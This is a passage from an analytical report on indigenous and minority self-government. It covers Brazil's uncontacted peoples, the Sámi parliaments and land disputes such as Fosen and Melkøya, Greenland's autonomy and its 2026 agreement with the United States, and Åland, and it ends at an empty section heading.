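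These figures come from the government, but satellite monitoring also shows that mining fell. Maintaining the gains required around a billion reais in emergency funds for 2024 alone, and some miners moved to other indigenous territories. Mercury will stay in the rivers for decades. In 2022, researchers from the public health institute Fiocruz tested about 300 people in nine Yanomami villages and found mercury in every person tested.

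### Peoples who refuse contact

Some peoples in the Amazon avoid all dealings with outsiders. Most of these peoples probably know that outsiders exist, and many descend from survivors of massacres during the rubber boom a century ago. They shoot arrows at intruders, plant sharpened stakes on paths, or move away. Funai has around 115 reports of such groups in Brazil and has confirmed fewer than 30. The campaign group Survival International counted 196 worldwide in 2025, most in Brazil, and warned that half could disappear within ten years. That forecast is a judgement about threats such as logging and mining, since nobody can take a census of these groups.

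Until 1987 Funai tried to win these peoples over with gifts of knives and pots. Contact was often catastrophic because they had no immunity to common diseases. The Panará numbered several hundred when officials made contact in 1973, and two years later 79 were left. Field agents led by Sydney Possuelo then persuaded Funai to stop. Its teams now look for footprints and abandoned camps, fly over gardens and guard the routes into these peoples' land. They make contact only if a group seeks it or faces immediate danger.

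In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* that this policy leaves small groups to die out, and that contact will happen anyway, through loggers who carry influenza and can't provide medical care. They proposed planned contact, with a medical team that stays for the long term. Their argument about disease is strong, but the plan needs the state to keep a clinic running for decades, and the Yanomami lost theirs within a few years. The plan also overrides these peoples' refusal of contact, which they have expressed about as clearly as they can.

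Isolated peoples cannot apply for demarcation or prove where they were in 1988. Where Funai has evidence of a group but no finished demarcation, it issues a temporary order that bans outsiders from the area. These orders expire, and under Bolsonaro, Funai renewed some of them for only six months at a time, including the one for the Piripkura, whose two known members in the forest live on about 243,000 hectares in Mato Grosso. Land grabbers had reason to clear forest and wait, because they might be able to register the land if an order lapsed.

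Apib took the matter to the Supreme Court in 2022 on behalf of isolated peoples who have never heard of either institution. Justice Edson Fachin required the government to keep renewing the orders until demarcation is complete. Neighbouring peoples also act for isolated groups. In the Javari Valley, which has more isolated groups than anywhere else, the indigenous association Univaja runs its own patrols. Bruno Pereira, who helped organise the patrols, had led Funai's unit for isolated peoples until the government removed him in 2019. It later gave the post to a former missionary. Illegal fishermen murdered Pereira and the journalist Dom Phillips in the valley in 2022.

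Most of the confirmed groups have survived almost forty years under the no-contact policy, though they have no vote, lawyer or trade and cannot know whether Brazil is keeping its promise. If protection depended only on what the weaker side could do in return, we would expect them to have lost everything. Part of the reason they survived is that much of their land is remote and was worth little to anyone until roads approached. The rest of the reason is that a few dozen field agents, their indigenous neighbours and some judges have protected them, though these people gain little from it.

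In Rondônia, where ranches had replaced most of the forest, Funai protected about 8,000 hectares for one man, the only survivor after gunmen killed the rest of his people. He refused all attempts at contact for 26 years, and outsiders never learned his name or language. Soon after he died in 2022, ranchers asked for the land.

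## Sámi parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland: a voice without a veto

The Sámi are the indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden and Finland and of Russia's Kola Peninsula. Estimates of their number run from 50,000 to 100,000, and about half live in Norway. Unlike the isolated peoples of the Amazon, who depend on outsiders to speak for them, the Sámi elect three parliaments, one each in Norway, Sweden and Finland. These parliaments have their own staff and lawyers and meet regularly with ministers, but none of them can stop a mine, a dam or a wind farm.

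### From the Alta dam to three parliaments

In the 1970s Norway planned a dam on the Alta river that would have flooded the Sámi village of Máze. A smaller plan spared the village but still disturbed reindeer pasture. In 1979 Sámi activists went on hunger strike outside the Storting, Norway's national parliament. In January 1981 some 600 police officers removed protesters who had chained themselves together at the building site. The Supreme Court upheld the project in 1982, and the power station opened in 1987.

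The protesters failed to save the river, but their campaign helped change government policy on Sámi rights. The Norwegian government had appointed a committee on those rights in 1980, and the committee's work led to the Sámi Act of 1987 and an elected Sámi Parliament. Sweden and Finland followed with their own laws in the 1990s. Voters must regard themselves as Sámi and, in most cases, show that the Sámi language was spoken in their family.

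| | Norway | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First met | 1989 | 1993 | 1996 |
| Members | 39 | 31 | 21 |
| Registered voters | about 25,000 | over 9,000 | about 6,000 |
| What it runs | Grants for language and culture, Sámi heritage sites | Grants, reindeer administration, appointments to the Sámi school board | Grants for language and culture |
| State's duty to consult it | By agreement in 2005, by statute in 2021 | By statute in 2022 | By statute since 1995 |

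Norway's Sámi Parliament can also formally object to a local land-use plan, which sends the decision to a ministry. Sweden's parliament is also a government agency, so it has to carry out the policies of ministers whom its members may oppose.

None of the parliaments can levy taxes, so they depend on state grants. In October 2026 Norway's Sámi parliament asked for 767.5 million kroner on top of its existing grant, which would have brought the total to over 1.5 billion. It wanted the money without conditions and linked the request to the damage done by Norway's former assimilation policy (Eira and Bruun-Solbakk (2026), in *Statsbudsjettet 2027*). The next day the government proposed 807.3 million, roughly what the parliament already had (Bruun-Solbakk, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Regjeringen vil gi Mari Boine 200.000 kroner i lønn*).

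About 500 million kroner of the request was for two museum buildings, so the parliament wanted perhaps a third more for its regular work, rather than double. But it had to request both in the same way, and the council member responsible for its budget was already worried about cuts. The Sámi Parliament will control only about 40% of the roughly two billion kroner the government plans to spend on Sámi purposes in 2027. Ministries will distribute the rest.

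### Land rights come from long use

Rights to reindeer pasture belong to the herding groups, villages and families who have used the land for generations. A Sámi Parliament does not own the pasture and cannot give it away, and a court can recognise these rights regardless of the parliament's position.

The state was long considered the owner of about 95% of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county. The Finnmark Act of 2005 transferred that land to a new body, the Finnmark Estate (FeFo). The Sámi Parliament and the county council each appoint half of its board. FeFo holds the land for everyone in Finnmark, Sámi or not.

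The act also set up a commission to find out who had acquired rights through long use. Its decisions can go to a special land tribunal and then to the Supreme Court (Varsi and Porsanger, 2026, *Omkampen om Norges nest største kommune*). In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the residents of Karasjok, a mostly Sámi municipality, collectively owned all of it. A new trial began in October 2026 over whether local village groups own, or have the sole right to manage, five areas within it. FeFo, whose board is half chosen by the Sámi Parliament, is defending the case against the Sámi villagers and warns that other people would lose rights if the villagers won.

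Girjas, a single reindeer-herding community, won the most important victory for Sámi land rights in Sweden. Since 1993 the authorities had issued licences for small-game hunting and fishing on the mountain land that Girjas uses. Girjas sued in 2009, arguing that it alone had the right to issue them. The state replied that it owned the land and that herders had only the rights the Reindeer Husbandry Act gave them.

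The act does not let herding communities license hunting and fishing to others, so Girjas would have lost on the statute alone. But in January 2020 the Swedish Supreme Court ruled that Girjas had an older right, because the Sámi had hunted and fished there since at least the eighteenth century with little competition, and the state had never clearly taken the right away. The court also made allowances for the Sámi having left few written records, which Australian judges were much less willing to do for the Yorta Yorta.

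Girjas now sells the licences. Sweden has about fifty other herding communities, and each would have to prove its own history in court to win the same right, which took Girjas eleven years. Most Sámi in Sweden belong to no herding community and gained nothing directly. Herders in the region reported threats and mutilated reindeer after the ruling.

Finland has recognised fewer Sámi rights to land and water. The state claims about 90% of the land in the Sámi home region, though in 2022 the Supreme Court acquitted several Sámi who had fished in their home rivers without state permits.

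### Fosen: a violation that kept running

In 2010, regulators licensed four wind farms on the Fosen peninsula in central Norway. Two of them, Storheia and Roan, were planned for winter pasture that Southern Sámi herders needed in years when ice covered the grazing elsewhere. The herders went to court, but the government let construction go ahead before the case was over. In 2018, a UN committee asked Norway to suspend work at Storheia while the committee considered a complaint, and Norway declined.

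The wind turbines were already running when the case reached the Supreme Court of Norway (2021). The case depended on Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects minorities' right to enjoy their own culture. A lower court had proposed feeding the reindeer in enclosures over the winter, with the wind company paying about 90 million kroner. The Supreme Court rejected this, partly because it was so far from traditional herding. Without the winter feeding, losing the pasture would threaten herding on Fosen in the long run.

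All eleven justices agreed that the licences were invalid. They accepted that Norway needs renewable power but held that a state cannot simply weigh a violation of Article 27 against the public benefit. They said a conflict with another basic right, such as the right to a healthy environment, might be different, but Norway could have produced the same power at sites that did less harm to the herders. The Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment* calls the decision historic.

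The court did not say what should happen to the 151 turbines (The Guardian, *Norway court rules two windfarms harming Sami reindeer herders*, 2021), and they kept running. In February 2023, 500 days after the judgment, young Sámi and environmental activists occupied the energy ministry and then blocked the entrances to other ministries. The prime minister apologised to the herders, and the government admitted that the violation was continuing.

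The southern herding group settled that December. It gets about 7 million kroner a year while the licence lasts, or some 175 million over 25 years, and a veto over any extension. The state also promised to find more winter pasture. The northern group settled in March 2024, in a deal that also included extra pasture. The herders consented, which the Sioux never did over the Black Hills, but they had to bargain when the turbines were already standing and unlikely to be removed.

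Sweden complied with the Girjas ruling at once, which cost it some hunting and fishing fees. Complying at Fosen would have meant dismantling about half the capacity of a project that had cost some 11 billion kroner. Norway may face the same dilemma at Øyfjellet, another large wind farm. An appeals court found its licence invalid in June 2026 because of inadequate assessment, and the company has appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Øyfjellet Wind anker ugyldig konsesjon til Høyesterett*.

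### Melkøya: consultation on the parts

Melkøya is an island off Hammerfest, in Finnmark, where the oil company Equinor liquefies gas from the Barents Sea. The plant burns gas for its own power and emits around a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In August 2023 the Norwegian government approved a plan to run it on grid power from 2030.

The project needed approval for changes at the plant and for two new power lines, and the energy ministry granted everything on the same day. The ministry had consulted the Sámi Parliament about the power lines but not about the plant, although the plant was the reason for the lines. According to the judgment of the district court that heard the case (Oslo tingrett, 2025), the parliament had asked before the approval to be consulted about the plant too. The ministry refused that request two days after granting the approval.

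The parliament was mainly worried about the power projects that would follow. The plant will draw an extra 350 megawatts in a region that already imports power in winter, so somebody will probably want to produce more power there. Naturvernforbundet i Finnmark (2026), the regional branch of an environmental group, counts ten wind power areas and four power lines in what it calls the Melkøya power package.

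The Sámi Act requires consultation on measures that may affect Sámi interests "directly". The district court accepted that more construction in Finnmark was likely, but not because of Melkøya alone, and treated this construction as only a possible, indirect effect of Melkøya. Each new wind farm would need its own licence, assessment and consultation. The court also reasoned that the effects of such projects would depend on their location and size, so there was little to study yet. An appeals court reached the same conclusion on 15 October 2026. The state's lawyer said after the ruling that the government had no duty to assess separate future projects that nobody had yet decided on or funded (Norberg (2026), in *Sámediggi vuottáhalai stáhtii*).

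That is reasonable for any single wind farm, but it makes the combined effect hard to challenge in time. The energy regulator itself had warned that the herding districts were close to the limit of what they could bear, and described the main power line as another step in piecemeal development. Suppose ten projects each take 5% of whatever pasture is left. Each looks tolerable, but together they take about 40%, and no one has to consult the herders about that total because it is never decided as a whole. Later assessments should count the earlier losses, but by then the plant will need the electricity.

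The government has a serious climate case. The change would cut the plant's emissions by about 850,000 tonnes a year, roughly 2% of Norway's total, and Equinor had rejected carbon capture there as far more expensive. The government also barred the plant from drawing the extra power before 2030, to protect the region's supply. But the same project would extract another 60 billion cubic metres of gas and keep the plant open until 2040. Burning that gas would release about 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, mostly abroad, while the change would save perhaps 9 million at the plant by 2040. Some of the gas would replace coal or other countries' gas, so the net effect on emissions is uncertain.

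The Storting came closer to stopping the project than the courts did. A majority had signalled support for giving the electricity to other users, but the motion failed in February 2026 after the Socialist Left Party changed its mind (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Fakta om Melkøya og elektrifiseringsstrid*).

The Sámi Parliament has to pay about 1.26 million kroner of the state's legal costs (Norberg (2026), in *Sametinget tapte mot staten*). Its own costs in the district court alone were 6.1 million, eight times the state's. Nearly all of this money comes from the state it was suing, though there is no sign that the government has used the grant to punish it. After the ruling, the Parliament was considering an appeal to the Supreme Court, which would need that court's permission.

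Even if the parliament had won, little might have changed, because it was suing over procedure. The ministry could have consulted it and approved the plan again, as Canada did with the Trans Mountain pipeline. At Fosen, the herders could argue that the wind farms themselves violated their rights, which consultation would not have remedied.

### Finland's dispute over who may vote

In Finland the longest argument has been over who counts as Sámi. The law of 1995 let people vote if they regarded themselves as Sámi and had a parent or grandparent whose first language was Sámi. It also admitted descendants, however distant, of anyone listed as a "Lapp" in old tax, land or population registers. The Sámi Parliament feared that thousands of people with one remote ancestor would join the electoral roll, and it rejected most such applicants. Many of them replied that their families were Sámi too and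 had lost the language to assimilation.

Finland's Supreme Administrative Court overruled the Sámi parliament to add four people to its electoral roll in 2011 and 93 more in 2015, often giving great weight to how strongly they identified as Sámi. Only about 3,000 people usually vote for the parliament's 21 seats, or about 140 per seat, so the 97 added voters could amount to about two-thirds of a seat.

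The UN Human Rights Committee found in 2019 that Finland had violated the Sámi's political and cultural rights, because its court had departed from the legal criteria and weakened the Sámi Parliament. In 2022 the UN's committee on racial discrimination also found against Finland. Neither committee could make Finland change the law, and several governments failed to get a reform through Finland's parliament. Meanwhile the Sámi Parliament's election board removed dozens of the disputed voters. The court put them back and ordered a rerun of the 2023 election.

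The Finnish parliament finally passed a reform in June 2025. It drops the old registers as a basis for voting, extends the language test to great-grandparents, and strengthens the authorities' duty to negotiate with the Sámi Parliament. On the main point, the reform adopts the Sámi Parliament's position. I think this is right, because a state that can add voters to a small people's electoral roll can weaken its parliament without changing its powers. Still, a language test is hardest on the families that assimilation affected first.

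### What consultation has changed

The Finnmark Act is the clearest case of consultation changing a decision. The government's first bill, in 2003, had no procedure for identifying existing land rights, and the Sámi Parliament rejected it. A Storting committee then negotiated directly with the Sámi Parliament and the county council, and added the commission and the tribunal. Without them, the Karasjok villagers would have had to rely on the ordinary courts.

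Some projects have also failed after Sámi opposition. In 2016 Norway's energy ministry overruled its own regulator and refused a licence for the Kalvvatnan wind farm because of its effect on Southern Sámi herding. In 2021 Lapland's regional council in Finland dropped a proposed railway to the Arctic Ocean from its plans. The railway also looked unprofitable, so Sámi opposition was probably not the only reason. The full effect of Sámi opposition is hard to measure, because developers who expect it may choose another site without ever making the first one public.

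Governments have overridden objections at least as often. Sweden approved an iron mine at Gállok in 2022 against the wishes of its Sámi Parliament. Norway let a copper mine dump waste in Repparfjord, a fjord in Finnmark. In July 2026 Norway's Sámi Parliament asked for a halt there, after the Supreme Court had struck down a permit for another fjord that the parliament considered nearly identical. The environment minister replied that the judgment concerned only the other fjord, but promised to act if it proved relevant elsewhere (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sametinget krever stans i Repparfjord-drift etter høyesterettsdom*).

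Timing explains some of the difference. When the ministry refused Kalvvatnan in 2016, the developer had not built anything, so it lost little more than its planning costs. The ministry had upheld the Fosen licences in 2013, and the turbines were already standing on the pasture when the Supreme Court ruled against them.

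## Greenland: autonomy widened by negotiation

No Sámi parliament can stop a mine, but Greenland's parliament stopped one in 2021. Greenland has about 57,000 people, nearly nine in ten of them Inuit, and belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, which pays for about half of its government. Over seventy years it has gone from colony to broad autonomy without a war and mostly through votes. (Sums are in Danish kroner unless marked otherwise. A US dollar buys between six and seven.)

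### From colony to self-government

Danish colonisation began in 1721, and a state trading monopoly kept most other outsiders away until the mid-twentieth century. In 1953 a new constitution made Greenland an ordinary part of Denmark, with two of the 179 seats in the Folketing, the Danish parliament. Greenlanders did not vote in the Danish referendum on the constitution. Their provincial council agreed to the change, but Denmark had not offered the council autonomy or independence.

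That same spring, Danish officials gave the Inughuit of the far north a few days to leave their village so that the United States could expand its air base at Thule. A Danish court awarded them modest compensation in 1999, but they never got the land back.

In 1972 about 70% of Greenlanders voted against joining the European Community, mainly to keep European trawlers out of their waters. Denmark as a whole voted yes, so Greenland had to join too. That outcome did much to create the demand for home rule. The later results in this table come from *Development of Autonomy in Greenland*.

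| Year | Question | Greenland's vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Join the European Community | about 70% against | Joined with Denmark in 1973 |
| 1979 | Home rule | 70.1% for | Began that year |
| 1982 | Leave the European Community | 53% for | Left in 1985 |
| 2008 | Self-government | 75% for | Began in 2009 |

After 1979, Denmark acted on every referendum result. It negotiated Greenland's exit from the European Community while remaining a member itself, and the European Union now pays for its boats to fish in Greenland's waters. Under home rule, Greenland took over taxes, fisheries, schools and, in 1992, health care. Denmark and Greenland continued to make decisions about minerals jointly, and each had a veto.

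### How the 2009 act works

The preamble to Denmark's *Act on Greenland Self-Government* (2009) recognises Greenlanders as a people under international law with the right of self-determination. The act lists 33 fields that Greenland may take over. Greenland can take over five of them, including road traffic, whenever it chooses. For the other 28, which include the police, criminal law and border controls, Greenland sets the date after negotiating with Denmark. Defence and foreign policy are not on the list.

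Greenland has to pay for each field of government from the day it takes it over from Denmark. It gets the buildings and equipment but no extra money. Taking over a service is much easier for a Native American tribe, which gets the federal funding along with it. Greenland took control of minerals in 2010 but has left most of the expensive fields, such as the police and the courts, with Denmark.

If the Danish and Greenlandic governments disagree about which of them is responsible for a matter, either can refer the dispute to a board with two members from each side and three Danish Supreme Court judges. The judges decide if the other four members cannot agree. Greenland's arrangement is better than Nunavut's, where the arbitration board could hear a dispute only if both sides consented, although Danish judges have the deciding votes.

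Independence begins with a decision by the people of Greenland. The Danish and Greenlandic governments then negotiate terms, which Greenland's parliament, Greenland's voters in a referendum, and the Danish parliament, the Folketing, must all approve. The Folketing could in theory refuse its consent or amend the self-government act, which is an ordinary statute. Danish politicians generally treat both as unthinkable, partly because the act rests on an agreement between the two governments.

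The legal basis of these rights is open to argument. The UN General Assembly accepted in 1954 that Greenland was no longer a colony. Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) explains how a government could argue from this that Greenlanders have already used their right to decolonisation, and that their present rights are a voluntary Danish grant. Such a grant might allow independence without guaranteeing that Greenland keeps all its territory until then.

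### The block grant and the mineral formula

Denmark's annual block grant, which Greenland decides how to spend, was 3,439.6 million kroner in 2009. Unlike the Robinson treaties in Canada, the act raises the payment every year with prices and wages. The grant is now around 4.5 billion kroner, roughly half of the Greenland government's revenue and nearly 80,000 kroner per resident.

Revenue from minerals belongs to Greenland, but once it passes 75 million kroner a year, Denmark cuts the grant by half of the excess:

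Grant = 3,439.6 − ½ × (mineral revenue − 75)

In millions of kroner at 2009 prices, this gives:

| Mineral revenue | Cut in the grant | Grant | Grant plus minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,439.6 | 3,439.6 |
| 75 | 0 | 3,439.6 | 3,514.6 |
| 1,075 | 500 | 2,939.6 | 4,014.6 |
| 3,075 | 1,500 | 1,939.6 | 5,014.6 |
| 6,954.2 | 3,439.6 | 0 | 6,954.2 |

Above the threshold, each extra krone from mining leaves Greenland half a krone better off. When the grant reaches zero, the two governments must negotiate how to share further revenue and whether the grant might resume. The formula covers licence fees, company taxes, public shareholdings and taxes on dividends, but not the income tax that miners pay on their wages, so a mine with many local workers is worth more to Greenland than the table shows.

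The cut also takes effect two years after the revenue arrives, because officials calculate it in the first year and apply it in the second. If a mine brings in 2,075 million in its only good year and then closes, Greenland still loses 1,000 million of its grant two years later.

Greenland's few mines have so far earned too little for the formula to matter much. It is still useful because the two sides agreed on it before there were large mineral revenues to divide. If mining booms, Denmark can expect to save up to the whole grant without breaking any promise, so it has less reason to take the minerals back.

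The grant clearly supports autonomy in everyday government, much as casino income does for some tribes. But it makes independence harder. An independent Greenland would have to replace the grant and also pay for everything Denmark still runs there.

### Kvanefjeld: a veto and its price

Kvanefjeld, a mountain near the small town of Narsaq in southern Greenland, contains one of the world's largest deposits of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. The ore also contains uranium. An Australian company, now called Energy Transition Minerals, began exploring there in 2007. Greenland had long banned uranium mining, but its parliament lifted the ban in 2013 by 15 votes to 14.

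Many people in Narsaq feared radioactive dust on their homes and sheep pastures. The party Inuit Ataqatigiit campaigned against the proposed Kvanefjeld mine and won the election of April 2021. That November, parliament voted 12 to 9 to ban mining any deposit with more than 100 parts per million of uranium, about a third of the concentration in Kvanefjeld's ore. Rare-earth projects below the limit could continue, including Tanbreez, a few kilometres away.

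Greenland could impose the ban without Denmark's approval. Allowing the mine would have required Danish cooperation, because exporting uranium affects foreign and security policy, which Denmark controls.

The company argues that its exploration licence entitled it to a mining licence once it had met the conditions, and that parliament changed the rules after the company had spent well over $100 million. Greenland replies that the licence never included a right to mine. The company demanded either permission to mine or damages of up to $11.5 billion, about $200,000 for every resident. An arbitration tribunal in Copenhagen decided in October 2025 that the dispute belonged in the ordinary courts. At the start of 2026, the company still had no mining licence for Kvanefjeld, and no court had ruled on damages.

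Greenland could veto the mine, but using the veto exposed a small government to a legal claim that could ruin it. A court is unlikely to award anything close to $11.5 billion for an unbuilt mine. Even a hundredth of that sum would be about a sixth of a year's block grant, though, and the next company that wants a licence can threaten a similar claim. Greenland would have been safer if it had settled the uranium question before letting anyone explore.

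### The coil campaign

From 1966 Danish doctors in Greenland fitted contraceptive coils to thousands of women and girls, many of whom had not agreed or did not know what the doctor was doing. Some were 12 or 13. By 1970 about 4,500 had coils, around half of those of childbearing age, and within a few years the birth rate had roughly halved. Danish officials had worried about the cost of housing and schooling a fast-growing population.

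Few of the women spoke about it publicly until Naja Lyberth, a psychologist who had received a coil as a teenager, did so in 2017. A Danish radio series uncovered the scale of the campaign in 2022. An independent inquiry published its findings in September 2025. It included accounts from more than 350 women, many of whom described lasting pain, infections or infertility. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in Nuuk, Greenland's capital, that month. Greenland's government also apologised, because some cases dated from after 1992, when it was running the health service. In December Denmark agreed to pay 300,000 kroner to each woman affected between 1960 and 1991, and planned to take applications from April 2026.

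Greenlanders were full Danish citizens throughout the 1960s and had two members in the Folketing, but this did not protect these women. Nobody wanted their land either, so the campaign shows that a state can seriously harm a people simply to save money. If 4,500 women claimed compensation, Denmark would pay 1.35 billion kroner, less than a third of one year's block grant. Many of the women affected died before Denmark offered anything.

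### The American claim

Denmark has sold territory to the United States before. In 1917 it gave up the Danish West Indies, now the US Virgin Islands, for $25 million in gold, after American pressure that included a threat of occupation, as Brookings recounts. The islanders had no vote. As part of the deal, the United States promised not to object to Danish control over all of Greenland.

Donald Trump proposed buying Greenland in 2019 and returned to the idea before taking office again in January 2025. That month, he refused to rule out using force to take it. In a poll the same month, 85% of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States and 6% were in favour. Greenland's parliament banned foreign political donations in February. After an election in March, four of its five parties formed a coalition under Jens-Frederik Nielsen, who later said that if Greenland had to choose between the United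 States and Denmark, it would choose Denmark.

Denmark refused to sell Greenland and spent heavily on defence. One package in 2025, worth 27.4 billion kroner, included a new Arctic headquarters in Nuuk, according to the Danish Ministry of Defence. Danish ministers repeatedly pointed to a 1951 treaty that already gave American forces wide access to the island. Talks at the White House on 14 January 2026 produced a working group but ended with what a Danish official called a "fundamental disagreement", Fortune (2026) reported. Denmark and seven other European countries then sent small numbers of troops to Greenland, and Trump threatened all eight with tariffs.

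On 21 January, in Davos, Trump ruled out force. He met NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, announced a "framework" for a deal and dropped the tariffs. Nielsen had not been part of the discussion and told reporters he did not know what was in the framework (Dawn's *Greenland PM says does not know what is in agreement*).

Months of quiet negotiation followed, this time with Greenland taking part, and Trump, Frederiksen and Nielsen signed an agreement in New York on 22 September. In the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, the United States reaffirms Danish sovereignty, recognises Greenlanders' right to self-determination and notes the independence procedure in the 2009 act. This makes it harder for Washington to argue that Greenlanders' rights are only a concession from Denmark.

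In return, the United States may expand its base at Pituffik, formerly Thule, open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and establish others after consultation. The three governments are to settle the details by mutual agreement. Under Article IV, a dispute that lasts 90 days goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, but the article has no rule for what happens if the ministers also disagree. According to The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026), a senior American official told Fox News that Denmark and Greenland would be consulted but would have no power of approval. The old question of whether a people can veto a decision or only be consulted therefore remains open for military bases in Greenland.

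The agreement also limits what Greenlanders can do with their autonomy. It gives Washington a say over sensitive foreign investments (Percival, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*, 2026), and its definition of sensitive activities includes resource extraction. The agreement has no end date, and an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and take on Denmark's obligations (ABC News, *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump*, 2026). The 1951 treaty, by contrast, was due to last only as long as NATO's founding treaty.

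Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November, with 16 of its 31 members voting for it and none against (B.T.'s *Grønlands parlament stemmer ja til USA-aftale* (2026)). Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, which left only a formal note to Washington before the agreement could take effect (ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026)). A week later Trump told reporters that "we got Greenland", which Danish officials called inaccurate (Percival's *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim* (2026)).

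### What protected the island

The Atlantic Council's *By taking a win on Greenland, Trump set US and allied security* suggests several reasons why Trump stepped back in January: Danish and Greenlandic resistance, European solidarity, worry in financial markets and unhappiness in Congress. These pressures all peaked within about a week, so nobody can say which was decisive, but the NATO alliance probably mattered most. The United States could have overcome resistance by Greenland and Denmark alone, and the other pressures existed largely because Greenland belongs to a NATO country.

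Greenland's strategic value was the reason for the threat, but the United States could already get most of that value by treaty. If full control of Greenland were worth 100 to Washington and the 1951 treaty already provided 90, seizing the island would gain only 10 while causing a crisis in NATO. The Sioux had no comparable way to give the United States most of the gold while keeping the Black Hills.

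Greenland's autonomy influenced the terms more than any other factor. Denmark signed for Greenland in 1951, and the Inughuit lost their village two years later. In 2026, Greenland's own prime minister signed the deal, which its parliament could have rejected.

Chatham House's *Denmark’s Greenland deal with Trump is a victory for diplomacy over bullying* (2026) credits Denmark with moving the dispute out of public view and addressing American security interests. Svendsen (2026), in *Trump’s Greenland Deal*, considers the American gains modest and largely available without threats. Both judgments are reasonable, but the threats did produce a concession. Greenland accepted permanent limits on its future independence after a year in which the United States, a much stronger country, had talked of taking it by force, so its consent was not entirely free.

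### Why Greenland did better than most

Because most Greenlanders are Inuit, Greenland can have an Inuit-led government without a rule about who counts as Inuit, so it has avoided Finland's dispute over the Sámi electoral roll. But Māori were also a large majority in New Zealand in 1840 and lost that position within twenty years. Greenlanders kept theirs because few Danes wanted to settle. The island is far from Copenhagen, ice covers four-fifths of it, and it has hardly any farmland apart from some sheep pasture in the south.

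Nobody in Greenland can own land privately. People own their houses and have a right to use the plots under them, so Jefferson's plan of letting debts force land sales could not work there.

Denmark had little to gain by refusing Greenland's demands. Governing Greenland costs Denmark money, and a refusal would have pushed more Greenlanders towards independence and embarrassed a democracy that criticises other countries over human rights. Granting autonomy let Denmark, a country of six million people, keep the unusual influence that Greenland gives it in Washington and NATO.

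All this fits the commitment problem, but it also means Denmark has built its good record without facing a severe test. Greenland stopped issuing new oil exploration licences in 2021, and no mine there has come close to earning the seven billion kroner a year that would end the grant.

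## Åland and South Tyrol: two internationally backed autonomies that lasted

Åland, a Swedish-speaking island group in Finland, has governed itself for over a century. Finland cannot amend Åland's autonomy act alone, whereas Denmark could in theory do so with Greenland's self-government act. German-speaking South Tyrol, in the Italian Alps, waited decades for Italy to keep a promise of similar autonomy.

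Ålanders and German-speaking South Tyroleans are national minorities, not indigenous peoples. Each group ended up in a foreign state because a border moved or a new state formed, and each lived much as the majority did. Their kin-states are Sweden and Austria, respectively. This report uses the two autonomies as a comparison because few guarantees to indigenous peoples have lasted.

### Åland and the League of Nations

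Russia took Åland from Sweden in 1809, together with the rest of Finland. After the Crimean War, Britain and France made Russia agree not to fortify the islands, which are close to Stockholm. When Finland became independent in 1917, some 7,000 Ålanders, nearly all the adults, signed a petition to rejoin Sweden. Finland offered them an autonomy act in 1920. They refused it, and Finland arrested two of their leaders for treason. Britain then took the dispute to the League of Nations.

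In June 1921 the Council of the League of Nations gave Finland sovereignty over the Åland Islands, and Finland undertook to guarantee the Ålanders their Swedish language, culture and customs, according to the preface to Finlex's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2021). Sweden and Finland agreed on the details of the autonomy, which the Ålanders had not asked for. Schools would teach in Swedish, islanders could buy back land sold to outsiders, and newcomers could vote in local elections only after five years. The Council would supervise, and Ålanders could send it complaints through the Finnish government. That October ten states signed a convention that kept the islands demilitarised, to Sweden's benefit, and made them neutral in war.

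The League dissolved in 1946, and no other body took over its supervision of Åland's autonomy. Åland's parliament had asked again to join Sweden, which showed no interest. When Finland rewrote the autonomy act, one draft included a new international guarantee, but the Soviet Union objected and Finland dropped it. A UN study in 1950 concluded that most of the League's guarantees to minorities had lapsed but that Åland's had probably survived. Even so, Ålanders no longer had anywhere to send a complaint.

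The act of 1951 gave Åland more powers. If the commitment problem were the only factor, we would expect Finland to have taken powers back at this point.

### A veto and a rule about who belongs

The act can change only if both parliaments agree. Finland's parliament has to follow the procedure for amending the constitution, and Åland's has to approve by two-thirds of the votes cast. The state cannot legislate in Åland's fields, as Finland's Constitutional Law Committee (Grundlagsutskottet) repeated in *Utlåtande GrUU 41/2026 rd* (2026). Those fields include schools, health care, policing and planning. Finland's president can annul an Åland law within four months, but only if it exceeds Åland's powers or affects state security, and only after asking the Supreme Court for an opinion.

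The right of domicile is a kind of local citizenship. Children who live on the islands inherit it from either parent. Other Finnish citizens can apply after five years of residence if they speak adequate Swedish. People without it cannot vote for Åland's parliament, and other laws restrict their ability to buy land or run a business.

This protects Ålanders against what happened to Māori, whom settlers outnumbered within twenty years. Åland has about 30,000 residents. If 10,000 Finnish speakers moved there, they could not vote in the next election for its parliament. The same protection disadvantages individuals, such as a Finnish nurse who has worked there for four years and has no say in how the hospital is run.

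The Finnish state returns to Åland the income and company taxes it collects on the islands and adds 0.47% of most of its other revenue. That percentage is slightly below Åland's share of Finland's population, which is about 0.54%. Finland's parliament needs Åland's consent to change the percentage, so it cannot easily underfund Åland while leaving the autonomy act in force.

### Åland since Finland joined NATO

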